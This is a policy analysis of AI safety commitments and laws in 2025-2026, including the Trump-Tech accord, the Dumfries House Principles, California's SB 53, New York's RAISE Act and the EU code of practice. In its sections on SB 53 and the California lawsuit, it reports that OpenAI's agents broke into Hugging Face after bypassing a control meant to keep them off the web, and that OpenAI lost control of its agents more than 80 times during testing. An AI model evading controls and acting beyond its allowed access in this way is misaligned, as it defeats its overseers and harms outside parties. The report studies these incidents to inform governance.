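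Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
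3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on what they find.

The third layer is the main advance on 2023, when nobody had settled who would do the auditing. But the auditor reports to the board, so the public may never see the findings. The auditor also checks whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a monitor works as designed even if the design misses most break-ins. Independent auditors in Responsible Care likewise certified a company's management system, not its emissions.

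The companies may not have had to change much. Deutscher notes that the signatories already had several of the practices in place, and that existing guardrails had not always worked, as at Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which largely lets them decide what their promise requires.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Asked about bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but Duball notes that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the FTC's power over deceptive practices is the closest American law comes to a general penalty for breaking a corporate promise. The FTC used that power against websites that violated their own privacy policies, but it is uncertain whether it could enforce a promise this vague.

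Reactions differed over what should follow the document. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The text supports either reading because it allows that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time, but commits the companies to them regardless.

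By the cost test in the first section, the companies had little need to offer more. Trump opposed new legislation, and the speaker of the House said agreement in Congress was "elusive". A federal law was so unlikely that autumn that a demanding promise would have gained the companies little in Washington. An easy promise still had some value, because the breaches had alarmed the public and might have changed the politics.

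### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, then worked out a text with them in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, along with others from government, universities and charities. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names the participants but lists no signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company "welcomed" the principles, which is a weaker commitment than signing them.

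Most of the ten principles from King Charles's AI summit are too general for a company to break. Examples are that AI is an engine of human progress, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Only the last is aimed squarely at frontier AI. Nobody will check whether companies follow the principles, and Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrases all ten.

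Each principle has more specific "practical implications", according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. That standard is clear enough to hold someone to, but hospitals, courts and schools make most of those decisions, and they did not write the principles.

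Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, also welcomed the text, but told the BBC that the recent cyberattacks showed companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners could still quote the principles against a company that ignored them. The Seoul commitments would be easier to use this way because they set a deadline for a document that campaigners could look for, but eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months after that deadline.

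## How AI companies' own frameworks became law

When AI companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, nobody could penalise a company that broke its word. California changed that for the largest developers with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which built on the companies' existing practice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

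### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. The company must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covers ten topics, such as how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that no human supervised.

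The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company decide what to promise. Suppose one company's framework promises an outside test before every release, while a competitor's promises outside tests "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

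A developer must also publish a report on each new model no later than the day it deploys the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety document. That delay would now be a violation, although an exception might apply, because Google called the release experimental and releasing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

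SB 53 lets companies rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have allowed this but required a written justification.

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI bill. Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53 in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Lawmakers then weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Analyses by a California State Assembly committee and California Legislature staff show some of the differences between versions of the bill.

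| | Earlier versions of SB 53 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None required |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |

The missing audit matters most because, without one, the Attorney General can learn of a broken promise only from the company's own reports, an employee or an outsider.

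### The first complaint

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, sets out both sides.

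OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said this model did not have that ability. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

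SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI's defence therefore fails if it misread the framework, even sincerely. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. That criticism is fair, because a company that explains its rule on release day can choose an explanation that fits the product.

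The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. OpenAI could have amended the sentence, published a reason and released the same model.

### The break-in that did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). The Act requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It recognises four kinds of incident, and the first three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. For example,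 a company doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone is hurt.

The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is closest to the Hugging Face incident, where the model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. But bypassing a control is not necessarily deception, and someone must still judge how much the catastrophic risk has grown. Wiener told Pho that the state should have adopted his original bill.

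The law's supporters had hoped it would produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while officials check their claims. It says California still needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports that point, because the state missed the most informative incident of the law's first year.

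### Suing under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

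Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports Bonta's allegation that the company obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

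Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI, and he does not have to show that anything met SB 53's definition of a critical incident. A company's broken promise can still matter, because the unfair competition law covers misleading statements. The Federal Trade Commission once held websites to their privacy policies in a similar way.

Private groups have used the same law. On 12 November the charity Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which develops the xAI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than money, which may help because the only remedy SB 53 reserves for the Attorney General is its penalty. But the unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves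 lost money or property, and most of the harm the groups fear has not happened yet.

The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A developer's lawyer might advise its executives to talk less about risk, which would leave the public worse informed.

### New York and Illinois

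Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

New York's legislature originally went further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's approach. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

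New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also gave its Department of Financial Services, which licenses crypto exchanges, a new office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet brought a case under it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union took a different route. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. It states the duties broadly, and a code of practice explains how to meet them.

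The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners could comment. The experts published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Its safety chapter requires a framework much like those companies had promised at Seoul, but they must send it to the AI Office and meet detailed requirements for setting risk levels, testing models and using outside evaluators.

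Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

A company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. One that refuses has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them, and the Commission has said such companies may face more requests for information. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that fell short during the first year as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

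| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who decides what a framework must promise | The company, on set topics | The company, on set topics | The company, within the code's requirements if it signs |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
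| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million. It would have to commit 600 separate violations to owe as much in California. The European code also requires companies to report cyberattacks involving a model within five days. It is less clear whether this covers a break-in by an experimental model that nobody in Europe can use.

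### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

A law that holds a company to its own promises gives the company a reason to word them carefully. American websites in the 1990s could avoid liability by promising nothing. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework, but they can still word it vaguely.

Anthropic split its promises between two documents in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Tether made a similar split when it launched one stablecoin to comply with American law and kept its main coin offshore. But Anthropic was not necessarily being evasive, since a company may be more willing to promise more than the law requires if a mistake will not be an offence.

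Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, which was in the voluntary document. The timing suggests that legal risk played a part, but the company gave other reasons, and the separate framework had already reduced that risk. SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Anthropic can therefore change the voluntary policy freely, but it cannot lawfully claim to be following the policy when it isn't.

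The law may still improve the average framework while weakening the strongest commitments. Eight Seoul signatories had no framework on METR's list in December 2025, and any of them large enough to be covered by SB 53 must now have one. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks before the law took effect, so scoring the 2026 versions on the same 65 criteria would be a good test of this.

In Europe, a signatory that wrote a vaguer framework would risk breaking the code, because outside experts decided what the framework must contain. But a company can decline to sign, as Meta did. Meta still has to satisfy the AI Act, so refusing gains it less than a vague framework gains a company in California.

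### Staying out, overriding and delaying

Some companies have kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from EU customers, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it excluded Europeans again from the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025. Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025. These decisions are poor evidence that companies were avoiding safety rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun, and Meta complained mainly about privacy law in 2024 and Apple about competition law. Withholding a product also differs from most regulatory arbitrage, in which the customer gets the same service under different rules.

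A company cannot easily escape California's law by moving its headquarters, because SB 53 defines a developer by the size of its models and its revenue, not its address. A federal override of state laws would be more effective. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered banning states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to add an override to the annual defence bill. Bonta and 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. That attempt also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

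Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, since fifty different reporting forms would waste money without making anyone safer. That case is weaker against the state laws passed so far, because New York copied most of California's text. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. Overriding state laws without a federal replacement would leave frontier AI in a regulatory gap again.

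Frontier developers have so far gained less from delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It did not propose changing the August 2026 date from which developers of general-purpose models can be fined.

### The proposals of late 2026

After the break-ins, industry leaders began to ask for outside testing, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several of the ideas. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to place outside evaluators inside their development teams. OpenAI backed it in September. Two weeks later Trump, who opposed new legislation, signed the voluntary accord with six companies, which let them promise outside assessment without a law. If Congress does not pass the bill before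 its term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could still veto it.

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The SEC supervises it and approves most of its rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. Without compulsory membership, that body would have the same weakness as Responsible Care, which members could leave and their competitors never had to join.

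Amodei's plan is the most demanding. In September he called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The legislation he outlined in November would require evaluators inside the companies, risk assessments and outside testing. It would also let the government block risky training and impose the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

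Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). California passed the first law on standards for AI audits in September, according to the same article. Such standards specify what auditors check, but companies also need a reason to act on the results.

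### What worked in aviation and nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry bodies were key to making flying and nuclear power safer, and that similar bodies could put AI companies' expertise to use.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, spend weeks at a plant and then grade it. The institute shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses the boss of a badly run plant in front of colleagues. The companies' shared insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums, so the company pays more. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", because another accident anywhere could have closed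 them all.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant in 1987. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and senior managers left. Its private criticism carried more weight once the government had shown that regulators would close a plant.

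Airlines learned to share their mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report errors to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for accidental violations they report. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on American airliners by 80% in ten years and reported a fall of 83%. Better aircraft and equipment would have produced some of that improvement anyway.

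AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate that nuclear operators had in the 1980s. The Hugging Face break-in brought subpoenas and calls for new laws that affected OpenAI's rivals too. But nuclear operators mostly had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company was no threat. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how a model works. Elon Musk proposed in September that companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Limiting testers to querying the models would better protect trade secrets, but the testers would learn little about how the models behave during training, when the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

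Reporting is easier to copy. A neutral agency could collect accounts of agents' misconduct, remove the companies' names and publish the lessons. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to do something similar by publishing an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027. But the law defines incidents narrowly, so the first summary may contain very little.

### Whose rules are they?

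Critics who allege regulatory capture say the largest companies want rules because rules will protect them from competitors. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he used the same term for Amodei's plan in 2026. The theory is sound, as the calculations in the first section showed.

Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. That answers the charge well for start-ups. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it has already spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, so the paperwork is unlikely to stop it. The extra cost falls on large companies that had published little, and they can afford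 it.

The late changes to SB 53 cut the penalty and removed the audits, which made the law cheaper for every large developer, including those that had lobbied against it. This suggests that if industry captured the law, it did so by weakening it rather than by raising rivals' costs.

Sacks's charge applies more strongly to the newer proposals. Mandatory evaluators and government approval could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, unless the law exempts small developers. A testing body designed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could also write tests that favor those companies' models and delay a competitor's release. FINRA's rules offer a partial safeguard by requiring that board members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. But few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test their models, and some of those who do will have worked for one of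 the companies or hope to.
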